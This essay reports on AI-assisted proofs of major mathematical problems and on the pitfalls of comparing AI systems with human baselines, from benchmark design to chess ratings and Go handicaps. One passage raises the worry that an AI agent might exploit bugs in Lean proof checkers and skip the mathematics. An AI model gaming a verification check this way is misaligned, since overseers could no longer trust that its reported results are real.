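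Alpöge worked with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude for about six weeks. By his own account, he supplied the starting idea of adapting an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles a similar question in a simpler setting. He also steered the work toward the right counterpart of that setting. Claude then produced much of the argument in areas that Alpöge says he has not mastered. He released the proof before he fully understood it.

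He published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Williams thinks that is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Nobody could referee that much code by reading it, but Lean is designed to make such reading unnecessary. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians had always had to check and recheck a proof by hand for small errors. In Lean, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

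A mistake could still slip in around the edges. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports how volunteers dealt with this in about a day:

- **The statement.** Lean can only confirm that the code proves the statement as written. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
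- **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code is exactly that statement.
- **The build.** Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file.
- **The proof.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner has not seen one do so without being asked to. He spent part of his leave that summer and autumn writing a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and he finished it just in time for the Riemann hypothesis.

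Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of the proof that passed the same kinds of check in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

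The proof is correct, but people do not yet understand it well. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI models, still takes thirteen statements from the Lean version without proving them. Tao's first impression was that the argument uses the full power of modern number theory, so Claude drew on a great deal of mathematics that people had developed over decades.

Few people expected the result so soon. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come around 2050, and Williams reports that experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

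### Who gets the credit?

Alpöge and Buckmaster had been working with Claude and OpenAI's Codex on fluid equations for nearly a year before OpenAI's announcement. They built on a method by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which Tao (2026) describes as repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples that the existing flow amplifies. The earlier method needed a force that was not quite smooth. With significant help from AI, Alpöge and Buckmaster made the force smooth for the Euler equations. They published earlier than planned, hours before OpenAI.

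Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI began this research after hearing about theirs, and asked whether the company had trained its model on their Codex sessions. He also says that OpenAI offered to let him write up its result but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author, because he works for a competitor. OpenAI replies that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication and that the proofs differ significantly. It recognised their priority on the forced Euler problem. In its announcement, OpenAI said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

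Outsiders cannot settle the question about training data, but both sides agree that OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour. Willison compares this to computer security, where word of an unpatched flaw can be enough to prompt others to send their agents looking for it. News that a problem can be solved helps a company decide where to spend millions of dollars, and here that news came from other people's work.

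It is unclear how much credit for the Riemann proof belongs to Alpöge's skill and how much to his access to better models and more computing. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, considers him perhaps the person most adept at getting new theorems out of AI, but does not know how much each factor contributes. OpenAI's September run is a rough comparison. Its agents, working with little human guidance, also had the Riemann hypothesis on their list but did not prove it. Alpöge and Claude proved it ten weeks later. His guidance may have made the difference, but he also had a different model, and OpenAI had taken agents off the other problems after a few days. Separating skill from access would require giving several mathematicians the same model and budget.

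### Is it less effort?

Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", and *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) starts from that remark. But Deep Blue took far more task-specific work. Hsu's team spent more than a decade designing chips that could only be used for chess. OpenAI built nothing specifically for fluid equations, and its staff spent less than a week on them.

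Most of the effort now goes into training the general model. If training costs G and people then use the model for n tasks, the cost per task is G/n plus the cost of running the model on that task. Suppose, for illustration, that G is a billion dollars. Spread over a thousand hard problems, that is a million dollars each. If the model were used for only one task, the training cost for that task would be the full billion, whereas the final training run of the Stratego program Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. A general model therefore saves effort when there are many different problems to solve, as in mathematics, but a specialised program is still far cheaper for one game with a fast simulator.

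The reported time for each success also leaves out failures. OpenAI's agents used 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and most of the Millennium problems on their list remained unsolved. People also still chose the problems, passed ideas between groups of agents, built Mathlib and the checkers, and, in Alpöge's case, supplied the idea that started the proof. On Arbital's scale, a program is "efficient" once human advice no longer improves its results, and Alpöge's case suggests that mathematical AI is not yet efficient.

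When a general-purpose model finds a proof that the best mathematicians had sought for decades, that is strong evidence of superhuman ability on that problem. It is stronger evidence than a contest score because nearly everyone able to solve the problem had the chance to try. It does not show how well the model would do on the next problem, and some of these models still get easy questions wrong.

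### Why mathematics and code?

During training, these systems use automatic checks to supply rewards for millions of problems that people could never grade by hand. When the model works on a new problem, the checks pick out the one correct attempt among thousands. Mathematics and programming have such checks, and text about both is plentiful for pretraining. An agent can also try a proof or a program any number of times without breaking anything, which a table tennis robot cannot do.

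People can do some of the checking. Three people verified the spanning tree algorithm, and human graders marked the Olympiad proofs. Skills that a model learns on checkable problems evidently carry over to similar work that only an expert can judge, but people disagree about how much further they extend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI very good at anything that "you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Williams thinks the ability may hardly extend beyond abstract fields, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

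Both could be right, because a wedding can't be tested definitively. The couple hold it once, the guests may disagree about how well it went, and nobody can run the other 9,999 plans to see whether one would have been better.

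## How is human performance measured, and what goes wrong?

A company can run a model on ten thousand questions overnight and run it again the next day. To test people on the same questions, it has to recruit them, explain the task, pay them and stop before they get tired. Researchers therefore tend to measure machines more thoroughly than people. But a claim that a machine is better depends equally on both scores, so if careless testing makes the human score too low, an ordinary machine can look superhuman.

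### How to make a human baseline

Suppose a company has written a 200-question test to show that its model reads contracts better than lawyers do. It first has to decide which lawyers to compare the model with. Newly qualified lawyers, people who read contracts every day and the country's leading specialists would give three different baselines, and only beating the specialists could show that the model is superhuman in the strict sense. A law firm considering the model needs to compare it with whoever does the work now. Waymo made that kind of choice when it compared its cars with the drivers already on the road.

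The company then has to recruit enough people. If lawyers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of n lawyers has a standard error of 10/√n, which is 5 points for four lawyers and 2 points for twenty-five. Suppose the model's true lead is 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 95% confidence level, the company needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/5)² ≈ 31 lawyers.

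The 1.96 comes from the confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If all the lawyers come from one firm, adding more won't help, because the baseline then describes only that firm.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list what AI developers should disclose when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. For a human baseline, they ask for the number of people, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. Much of their advice draws on a 2025 review of human baselines by Kevin Wei and colleagues.

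People and models should answer the same questions, with the same instructions and marking. Developers often give people a shortened test to save money, which does little harm if they compare scores only on the questions that both groups answered. People may need a clearer layout than models do, since most of these tests were written for models.

The company should choose deliberately which tools people may use and how much time they get. Lawyers normally look things up, so a test without books or search measures what they remember. That can be worth measuring, but it is weak evidence of how well they would do the job. The company should also record how long people actually spent, because they may have rushed even if the limit was generous.

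Pay affects how hard people try. A flat fee rewards people only for turning up, so a bonus for right answers gives them a reason to take care. This is why the makers of Ataraxos paid Pim Niemeijer extra for each game he won. McCaslin and colleagues point out that unmotivated people produce a baseline that is too low. A low baseline makes the model look too dangerous in a weapons test and too capable in an advertisement.

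Finally, the company should report the spread of scores as well as the average. Suppose the lawyers' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 points and a standard deviation of 10. A model that scores 80 is well ahead of the average, but about one lawyer in six would beat the model, and the best of 31 would typically score about 90.

### What published baselines leave out

Many researchers skip these steps. Romero and colleagues, one of whom is Wei, summarise the faults the 2025 review found: small or convenient samples, people and models tested on different questions, and no account of uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues cite the review for another complaint, that companies describe a model as "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports on leading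 models with the full STREAM standard and found noticeable gaps between the reports and the standard.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, read 101 papers that introduced tests in which a model answers questions about a picture. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and about 21 of those said how many people took part. One paper stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. The original experimenters may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, but other researchers can't repeat a test without knowing its conditions.

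To find out how much such details matter, they tested people on 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. They reduced every question to two possible answers, so that guessing would score 50%. Participants saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes around it, or for as long as they liked. Participants read the question either before or after the picture.

| Time with the picture | Question first shown | Human accuracy |
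|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the picture | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | After the picture | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | Before the picture | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 20 models tested beat the people in the top row, but only six beat those in the bottom row. The full range overstates the problem in practice, since few researchers would use an 80-millisecond glimpse as their human baseline. But even when people had unlimited time, showing them the question first added 5.2 points, and a paper could easily fail to mention that choice.

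The number of possible answers mattered more. On four benchmarks that originally had up to five options, restoring the original options lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points. Model accuracy fell by a similar amount, so testing people on one format and models on another skews the comparison.

V*, one of the ten benchmarks, has questions about small details in large pictures. Its published human score is 98.95%, but participants in this experiment never averaged more than 60.6% on a sample of its questions. They saw every picture at a fixed size and could not zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see. Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first, giving unlimited time and allowing people to zoom where details matter. They call their own best condition a standard reference, not the limit of human ability.

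### Reading tests that machines "passed"

When *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced its set of ten English tests, language models trailed people by nearly 20 points. Four years later, seven systems ranked above the human baseline. Declerck and colleagues traced where the human scores came from and found several reasons to distrust the ranking.

People and machines mostly answered different questions. In BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the systems answered the full test set, while the human score came from a random 100 questions, about 3% of it. People scored 89.0% and the best of the leading systems 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the standard error of the human score is

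√(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

A 95% interval therefore runs from about 83% to 95%, so chance in the choice of questions could account for the whole lead.

The ten tests also differed in how people's answers were combined. For one about word meanings, the researchers averaged individuals' scores and got 80%. For most of the others, several people answered each question and the majority answer counted. If each person is right 80% of the time on two-option questions, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. The same people could score 80% or 94% depending on how their answers are combined, which a leaderboard does not show.

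Some of the official answers were wrong. One question asked what affects the motion of an object and offered both "Mass of the object" and "The object's mass". The answer key marked one as true and the other as false. A person who sensibly treats the two as the same loses a point, whereas a model trained on thousands of questions by the same writers can learn their habits. In some tests of whether one sentence follows from another, models did surprisingly well when they saw only the second sentence, because the workers who wrote the false examples had often just added a negative word.

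People had similar disadvantages on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in Wikipedia articles, where the best systems outscored them by 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 on the second. To measure human performance on the first version, the researchers scored one worker's answer against other workers' answers, so two people who chose slightly different words from the same sentence could count as disagreeing. Declerck and colleagues conclude that these results do not show whether machines or people read better.

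Researchers then largely stopped using the tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pattern. Models first score below 50% on a new benchmark. Scores then climb and level off around 90% to 95%, and researchers blame the remaining errors on bad questions and move to a harder benchmark.

They checked that excuse on samples from fifteen older benchmarks, and it was partly true. Up to 30% of the reading questions had faults. One question in SQuAD 2.0 was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", because a worker had made an ordinary question unanswerable by changing "is" to "isn't". But after they removed or corrected the faulty questions, on most of the tests no leading model of January 2025 answered everything correctly. Researchers had moved on without finding out whether machines had surpassed people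 at these tasks.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language model benchmarks and found 29 on which the leading models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well. Their definition of a worn-out benchmark doesn't use human scores, partly because many benchmarks have none or measured them inconsistently. They also note that a benchmark can remain useful after models reach the human score, as long as it still shows which model is better.

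Some questions may have no right answer. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, most of them about social situations, morals or humour. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. A model that gave every official answer would beat people by 30 points overall, but this would mainly show that it had learned the opinions of whoever wrote the answers.

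### The FrontierMath contest

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, was more careful with its human baseline for FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 difficult mathematics problems. In 2025 it held a contest at MIT for about forty people, including exceptional undergraduates and specialists with more advanced training. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. They could search the internet and write programs, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside their team.

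The three best teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150 each. Harder problems earned more points, and teams got a bonus for each field in which they solved a problem, so that they would not spend all their time on the easiest questions. The teams were compared with o4-mini, OpenAI's best model on this benchmark at the time. It had one attempt at each problem and solved five.

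| Human score | Problems solved out of 23 | Share | Position of o4-mini, with 5 (22%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | about 4.4 | 19% | Ahead by less than one problem |
| Best team | 6 | 26% | Behind by one |
| All teams pooled | 8 | 35% | Behind by three |

The teams' scores ranged from 13% to 26%. The pooled score counts a problem as solved if any of the eight teams solved it. The same model answers score better than strong mathematicians working together, slightly worse than the best team, or well below all eight teams combined, depending on which row they are compared with.

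None of these differences is large enough to be convincing. On 23 problems, a score of 22% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 39%, which includes all three human scores. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this interval suggests because both sides answered the same problems, but a lead of one problem is still very weak evidence.

The average team score probably understates what experts can do, since no team had specialists in all four advanced fields. Pooling the teams' results, so that a problem counts as solved if any team solved it, corrects for this but gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. If each team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, at least one team would solve 1 − 0.81⁸ ≈ 81% of them. The pooled score was only 35%, so the teams must largely have solved the same problems. Epoch AI estimates that a fair human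 score for the contest is between the average and pooled scores, at about 20% to 30%.

Epoch AI also used the contest results to estimate human performance on the full FrontierMath benchmark, but its estimate of 30% to 50% has little support. Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest and 40% of the full benchmark. Reweighting the results to match the full benchmark raises the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. But the same calculation predicts 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19% on the full benchmark. The easier problems in the contest may have been easier than usual for their level.

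The choice of problems also favoured the human participants. Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning more than knowledge, so it picked problems that needed less background or suited the specialists who had signed up. FrontierMath covers more of mathematics than any one person knows, so the model's broader knowledge would have helped it more on a random selection. The length of the contest, however, favoured the model, which took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while survey respondents had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one. A longer contest might have raised the human scores considerably.

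Models have since far surpassed this level, as the proofs of 2026 show. The contest is still unusually informative because Epoch AI published the rules, prizes and results, which let anyone calculate a different human score.

### Doctors without a search engine

Epoch AI let its mathematicians use the internet, but medical studies often don't let doctors do so, even though doctors look things up every day. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) tested doctors and Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five members of a medical panel, including one who proposes diagnoses and one who argues against them. The doctor or the system starts with a short summary of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A second language model holds the case file and reveals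 only what is requested.

Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, diagnosed 19.9% of the cases correctly. MAI-DxO got 80%, or 85.5% in its most accurate version. The doctors were all generalists, and they worked alone without search engines, language models or any other online source. Nori and colleagues had a good reason to ban online sources, because the published cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. But a doctor with a puzzling patient would normally search, consult a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist.

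A trial of a different system gives a rough idea of how much search could have helped Microsoft's doctors. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), doctors diagnosed rare diseases first without help and then with it. The 40 doctors whose only help was the internet improved from 11.5% correct to 28.0%, a factor of about 2.4, though some of this gain may have come from practice in the first round. If search had helped Microsoft's doctors by the same factor, they would have reached about 48%. This is only a guess, because the cases and the doctors were different, but it suggests that Microsoft's system would still have led without the ban on search, though by less.

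A ban on tools is harder to defend when it applies to only one side. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) compares nine clinicians with a system that combines a language model and GraphRAG, a method of looking up facts in a structured database. Both received the same patient records, but the clinicians had to work without any references. Researchers can avoid this imbalance by giving the clinicians the same database, or by using unpublished cases and letting the clinicians search freely.

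Letting doctors use their usual tools complicates the comparison, because those tools increasingly include AI. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes an experiment with 101 experienced American doctors. Some could use only conventional resources, some could also use the language model GPT-5.4, and some could use anything, including AI products. Both groups with access to AI did better than the group without it. A baseline of doctors with their normal tools may soon measure people and AI together, so researchers have to report which tools the doctors had and whether they used them.

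### Comparisons at equal cost

Cost is also a condition of the test, and ignoring it can change who comes out ahead. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first ARC test of puzzles with coloured grids, while online workers averaged about 64% on one of the test's public sets. But o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, generating 5.7 billion tokens for a hundred puzzles. This cost about $3,000 per puzzle, whereas a person could solve one for about $5.

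For $3,000, one could pay 600 people to try the same puzzle and compare their answers. The group would very likely beat o3, because only some of its members would need to find the rule and explain it to the rest. Whether o3 was ahead therefore depends on whether it is compared with one person or with as many people as the same money would hire. Someone who only wants to know what machines can do at all may ignore the cost, but an employer has to consider it.

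The only cost the Microsoft study counted was the price of the medical tests and visits that each side ordered. The doctors spent an average of $2,963 per case. On its own, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, but its tests and visits cost $7,850 per case, so part of its advantage may have come from ordering more tests. One version of MAI-DxO got 79.9% right for $2,396, less than the doctors spent, so more testing cannot explain its lead. The totals leave out the cost of running the model, but that was about 15 cents a case, too little to affect the comparison.

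### Which people should machines be measured against?

Three proposals from 2026 would replace today's improvised baselines with more consistent ones. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a large sample of adults who have finished secondary school and who represent the population in age, background and other characteristics. The people and the AI system would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same access to tools. The result would be a profile showing what share of the sample the system beats at each of ten mental abilities, such as memory, attention and reasoning.

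Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind want a wide sample to cover the full range of human ability. They require people in the sample to have secondary schooling because many practical tasks depend on knowledge gained through education. Google DeepMind's earlier levels compared machines with adults who already had the relevant skill, which is a much harder standard for most professional work.

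A representative sample works well for finding what machines still do worse than ordinary people, but it can hardly ever show that a machine is superhuman, because the best performers are too rare. If one adult in 100,000 plays chess at a certain level, a random sample of 1,000 adults has only a 1% chance of including such a player. Burnell and colleagues say that a system in the 99th percentile of their sample would need further study before anyone drew conclusions.

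Equal access to tools is also hard to define. One approach counts a system's built-in tools as part of the system, which its proponents compare to saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They favor it for practical reasons, since companies often don't disclose how their systems work and customers use the whole product anyway.

Romero and colleagues object to relying on any one sample, because researchers mostly test students, colleagues or online workers, who tend to come from rich countries. Their worldwide scale of question difficulty also lets researchers replace an old test with a harder one without recruiting new volunteers. An ordinary human baseline becomes useless when the test is replaced.

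The scale also measures separately abilities that a single score would combine. By its calibration, current models compare better with people in knowledge than in other abilities. The comparison relies on a language model's estimates of how most of the world's people would perform, so small differences are not very reliable.

In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that developers build whatever benchmarks reward, so tests of machines against people encourage developers to build machines that replace people. They want more tests of how well a person and a machine work together, which would reward a machine for asking useful questions, expressing uncertainty and helping its user learn. Because such tests are slow and expensive, they would keep cheaper tests of the machine alone for screening, use simulated people for most development work, and save real participants for systems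 close to release. They accept that simulated people lack much of the fatigue and bias of real ones.

The practical case does not depend on their worry about replacement. They cite research in which making a model more accurate when working alone made the team of person and model less effective, because people could no longer predict when the model would be wrong. The rare-disease trial shows a similar risk alongside a large benefit. Doctors who had both the specialised model and the internet diagnosed 49.4% of cases correctly, compared with 28.0% for those with the internet alone. But they also reported high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the other group.

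## How is ability measured once it exceeds the best human's?

A human baseline stops being informative when the human loses nearly every game. Suppose one chess program is rated 800 Elo points above the world champion and another is rated 1,200 points above. The Elo formula predicts that over a hundred games, the champion would take about one point from the weaker program and a tenth of a point from the stronger one. Both matches would end close to 100–0, so the results would hardly show which program is better, let alone by how much.

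A similar problem arises when people grade a machine's answers instead of competing with it. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, the risk researcher Manheim imagines someone in 1970 who wants to measure progress in chess programs. Grandmasters could mark each move as good or bad, and for decades their marks would rank the programs correctly. By the late 1990s the marks would stop being reliable, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won games, and a program could lose marks for playing better than the grandmasters.

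### Ratings among machines

Chess programs avoid the problem by playing each other. CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who test chess programs, based its blitz list of 16 May on almost two million games between 2,782 programs. Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processors, came first with a rating of 3792. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, which is 910 points lower. Taken at face value, the two numbers give

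expected human score = 1 / (1 + 10^(910/400)) ≈ 0.0053

or about one draw in 95 games.

This figure is doubtful because Carlsen earned his rating in slow games against people, while Stockfish earned its rating in fast games against other programs. Adding 500 points to every rating on a list would change none of the predictions made from it, so ratings from two lists can be compared only if enough games connect their players.

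The choice of rating list can change the result a great deal. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. Both lists are for forms of chess that start with the pieces shuffled, so neither suits a comparison with Carlsen. Anyone who made the comparison anyway would predict one human draw in about 530 games from the first list and one in about 120 from the second.

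Points may also be worth less on one scale than on another. Computer Chess Index (2026), a hobby project, rates programs from their games against each other and also runs some of them on the chess site Lichess. In its rough fit, a 100-point lead among programs corresponds to about 55 points on Lichess, though the project warns that the scales are not directly comparable. If CCRL's scale were stretched by the same factor relative to the human one, Stockfish's lead over Carlsen would shrink from 910 points to about 500, and he would score about five points in a hundred games instead of half a point. Nobody knows the right factor for grandmasters, who rarely play serious games against full-strength programs on equal terms.

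Draws complicate comparisons even within one pool. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other programs. Stockfish won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358, for a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. Without the draws, the score would be 87% and the lead about 330 points. As programs make fewer losing mistakes, more of their games end in draws and the differences between their ratings shrink.

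Testers therefore also count pairs of games, in which two programs play the same opening once with each colour. The Stockfish team reports that version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18 and won more than three times as many pairs as it lost. Adding up such gains across versions can exaggerate progress, because each version faced its predecessor. For example, the gap between versions 3 and 13 was 631 points in the team's tests but 379 on a public list.

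Testers also have to choose the hardware. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors, while its rival Leela needs a graphics processor, so there is no obvious way to give them equal computers. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder (2026) agreed with another tester's suggestion that no fair configuration existed.

Machine ratings still reliably rank programs that have played thousands of games under the same conditions. They also clearly show that the best programs are far ahead of people, though the size of the gap is uncertain by hundreds of points. However, they cannot reveal a weakness that every program in the pool shares, because no opponent would exploit it.

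### Handicaps

A handicap makes it possible to compare a program with people even after it surpasses the best of them. The size of the advantage a champion needs to have an even chance against the program measures the program's lead.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. He started each game with two stones on the board and had five hours of thinking time, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

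| Date | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo | Shin resigned after 245 moves |
| 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points |
| 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points |

Two stones are worth about 17 points at the start, so KataGo made up about 12.5 and 5.5 points in the two games it lost. These figures measure the difference in skill only roughly, because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points for safety. Shin planned his games around protecting his lead. In the second, he chose a long standard opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third, he avoided complicated fights and held on to territory.

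Three games give only a very rough estimate. If the handicap made the sides exactly equal, Shin would win at least two games out of three half the time. A 95% interval for his chance of winning a game under these conditions runs from about 9% to 99%. Still, he did better than expected. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, cites Korean reports that KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals and that people in the Go world would have considered a single win a success.

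Many headlines left out the two-stone handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits it, and its opening sentence calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Even ignoring the handicap, he was not the first. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* had earlier reported that an amateur won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, with help from researchers whose program had found a weakness in it. In Korea, 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) presents the result as a human triumph over the AI god of Go and does not mention the handicap in its headline or summary.

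If a report leaves out the handicap, readers could easily conclude that the best player had caught up with the machine, when he had needed two stones and far more time to compete with it. The omission could also make KataGo's wins look less impressive. After the first game, 이 (2026) wrote a headline about Shin's failure to overcome AI, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, that did not mention he had lost with two extra stones. Other journalists were more careful, such as 한 (2026), who put the two-stone handicap in the headline *신진서, AI 카타고에 2점 접바둑 승리, 기신전 승부 원점...카타고 첫 패*.

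Chess players use a similar handicap, knight odds, in which the program starts without one of its knights. Between masters, a missing knight normally decides the game. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 at these odds. Leela's developers have since adapted their program to such games, and it has beaten grandmasters in fast games online.

This is partly because an ordinary chess program chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply as well as it would. If it is a knight down, every move loses against such an opponent, so it has little reason to prefer a confusing position in which a person might go wrong. Leela's developers can instead set it to expect a weaker opponent. The handicap a program can overcome therefore depends on the time limit and its preparation for handicap games, as well as its strength in ordinary chess. There is also no standard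 way to convert a handicap in knights into one in Go stones, so these matches cannot show whether programs are further ahead of people in chess or in Go.

### Perfect play

In a solved game such as draughts, researchers can compare a program's moves with perfect ones, so they don't need an opponent. Chess remains unsolved, but databases give the result with perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Researchers can use them to identify mistakes, such as a move that turns a won position into a draw, without relying on a grandmaster's judgment.

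Counting such mistakes gives an absolute error rate, which can distinguish between programs that may both beat every human, such as one that errs once in a thousand positions and one that errs once in a million. In 2016, Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan applied the same method to people, using endgame databases to find the mistakes in a large collection of human games. The difficulty of the position predicted mistakes better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock did.

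The databases cover only the end of the game, and a program that plays endings perfectly may make mistakes much earlier. Perfect play is also a different goal from beating people. In a drawn position, every move that preserves the draw counts as perfect, but some set traps and others lead to a dull game. A program that chose among them at random would never lose, but it might draw with masters whom an imperfect but more aggressive program would beat, and so end up with a lower rating.

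In games with hidden information, researchers can measure ability by exploitability, the amount a player loses to an opponent who knows its strategy. They can't compare each move with a perfect one, because these games have no single perfect move in each position. Exploitability can be calculated exactly only in games small enough for a computer to work through, and Stratego is too large.

### Experiment as the judge

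Experiments can answer many scientific questions whose answers no person could have predicted. A protein, for example, is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and nobody can work out that shape by looking at the chain. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested predictions of these shapes every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. They give entrants only the amino acid sequences, and independent assessors later compare the predictions with the measurements.

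The main score, GDT, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom. If the four percentages are 70, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 87.5.

In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, informally regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. AlphaFold 2 typically misplaced the protein's backbone by about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. It is hard to think of a stronger human reference group than the competing research teams, which used their own software and many of which had worked on the problem for decades.

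Even so, the measurements contain errors, which limit what the contest can show. Suppose a measured position is typically off by 0.5 ångströms and a program's prediction is independently off by the same amount. The typical difference between them is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 ångströms. A perfect program would still differ from the measurement by 0.5, so eliminating the program's error would reduce the measured difference by less than a third. Proteins also bend, so a prediction can differ from the shape in a crystal and still match a shape the protein takes in a cell.

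The experimenters may come to rely on the program as well. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors in 2020, had spent about ten years trying to interpret X-ray data from one protein, and AlphaFold's prediction let his group do it in half an hour. This is strong evidence that the prediction was useful, but a structure solved with a program's help is a less independent test of that program than one solved without it.

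A CASP score also applies only to the kind of molecule tested. When the 2022 contest included RNA, a relative of DNA that folds into complex shapes, groups that relied on expert judgment and older methods beat those that relied on neural networks.

### Forecasts

Forecasts have a similar judge, because events eventually show which of them were better. Researchers usually compare forecasters with the Brier score, the average of

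(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares language models' forecasts on new questions about future events with those of superforecasters, people selected for their excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. By extending the trend, the institute estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Laboratories have released much stronger models since, so the 2025 scores probably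 understate what current systems can do.

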